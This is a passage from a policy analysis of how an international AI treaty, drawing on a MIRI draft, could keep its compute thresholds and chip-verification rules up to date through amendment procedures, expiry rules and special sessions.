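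States could instead develop the verification methods first. In the MIRI team's illustration of how such an agreement might come about, the United States and China test ways of verifying chip use while they are still negotiating, and the limits take effect later. If the talks on sharing tests produced a method that both governments trusted, they could use it under a later treaty without waiting for a new method.

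### Rules that expire

Verification rules could expire after a fixed time unless states renewed them, which would force members to review ageing methods regularly. But if a rule lasted two years and renewal used the full Article XV procedure, a state would have to propose renewal by day 370 of the rule's term. If the state also allowed time for an objection and a wait for the annual Conference, it would have to propose renewal by day 5, before inspectors had learned anything from using the rule.

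The bigger problem is that if renewal fails, the ban remains but the rule for checking it lapses. That benefits states that want less inspection, and they could cause it just by delaying the vote. An expiry date would thus give them a new opportunity to weaken verification every two years.

The AI Act avoids this through automatic renewal. The Commission's power to change the thresholds lasts for five years and continues for another five unless the Parliament or the Council of the EU opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but changes already in force under it remain valid, according to the copy of the Act on ai-act-law.eu.

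Expiry makes more sense for emergency measures. In the MIRI draft, an urgent change to a threshold lapses after 30 days unless both Council members support it, so the Director-General cannot impose a lasting rule alone. But 30 days may be too short for some changes. The draft gives states 120 days after it enters into force to move their larger chip clusters into monitored sites. MIRI mentions that the technical body might later lower the minimum size of a large cluster from 16 H100s to 8. If the Director-General did so in an emergency, the measure could lapse before owners had moved their chips.

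An expiry date for verification rules would work better if a stricter rule took over when renewal failed. For example, sites that had used the sealed recording devices would have to admit resident inspectors. Operators would then have a reason to support renewal, since they would presumably prefer the devices to the inspectors.

### Combining the designs

Three changes to Article XV would together help keep an AI treaty's verification rules in step with its requirements, though no single one would be enough. First, the treaty would fix what operators must prove, and a technical body would choose the method. Second, an objection would lead to a special session of the Conference within 60 days. Third, a new threshold would take effect as soon as operators had been given enough time to install what they needed to prove compliance.

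In the example, the Council would keep its 90 days to make a recommendation on the threshold, and states would keep their 90 days to object. Meanwhile, the technical body would choose the devices by day 90, and operators would install them by day 270. If a state objected to the threshold on day 180, the Conference would decide by day 240. The threshold would take effect on day 270 whether or not a state objected.

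The table compares the designs, with the day on which the new threshold applies followed by the day on which inspectors can check it.

| Design | Nobody objects | One state objects | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XV unchanged | 360 / 360 | 360 / 725 | 365 days |
| Shorter periods | 90 / 240 | 90 / 270 | 180 days |
| Ten objectors needed | 360 / 360 | 360 / 360 | None, or 365 days if ten object |
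| Technical body chooses the method | 360 / 270 | 360 / 270 | None |
| Threshold tied to the check | 360 / 360 | 725 / 725 | None |
| Combination | 270 / 270 | 270 / 270 | None |

In the second column, a state objects to the device rule, except in the last row, where it objects to the threshold. The fourth row would be worse if a state objected to the threshold, because the threshold could then be delayed until day 725 even though the devices were ready. In the combination, the special session prevents this delay.

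The combination saves time mostly by doing things in parallel, so some parties would have to act before the outcome is certain. Operators would start buying devices on day 90, when the Conference might still reject the lower threshold. If it did, the devices would still make cheating on the old threshold harder, but a company could fairly ask who would pay for them.

Developers would have as little as 30 days' notice between the Conference's decision and the new threshold taking effect. A company in the middle of a run of between 10^24 and 10^25 operations would have to stop and lose its work. If the treaty let it finish, others would hurry to start large runs before the deadline. One compromise would be to exempt only runs that a developer had declared before day 0. The Convention's drafters included no such transition rules, and the Secretariat had to improvise them in 2020.

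National law could also fall behind, as it did in Canada after the Novichok change. Parliaments could pass laws in advance that automatically apply the technical body's decisions, but they would give up a further chance to consider each one.

The 60-day limit on calling a special session carries a political risk. Russia and its opponents used the long wait in 2019 to reach a consensus, and a quicker session might have ended in a vote that Russia lost. An AI treaty could survive a vote that went against many of its members, but perhaps not one that went against the United States or China.

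The right to withdraw would also protect an outvoted state less than it does under the Convention, where the state can normally leave before the change applies. Under the combination, a state that lost the vote on day 240 and immediately gave 90 days' notice would leave on day 330, so the new threshold would bind it for about two months.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Even afterwards, other states could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from developing superintelligence. The team justifies these barriers by arguing that one country's departure could start a race. The barriers also mean that a government outside the Council would be bound by later changes to the thresholds and inspection methods that it could not vote on or escape. Such a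 government would have strong reasons to demand a firm limit on what those changes could require before it ratified the treaty.
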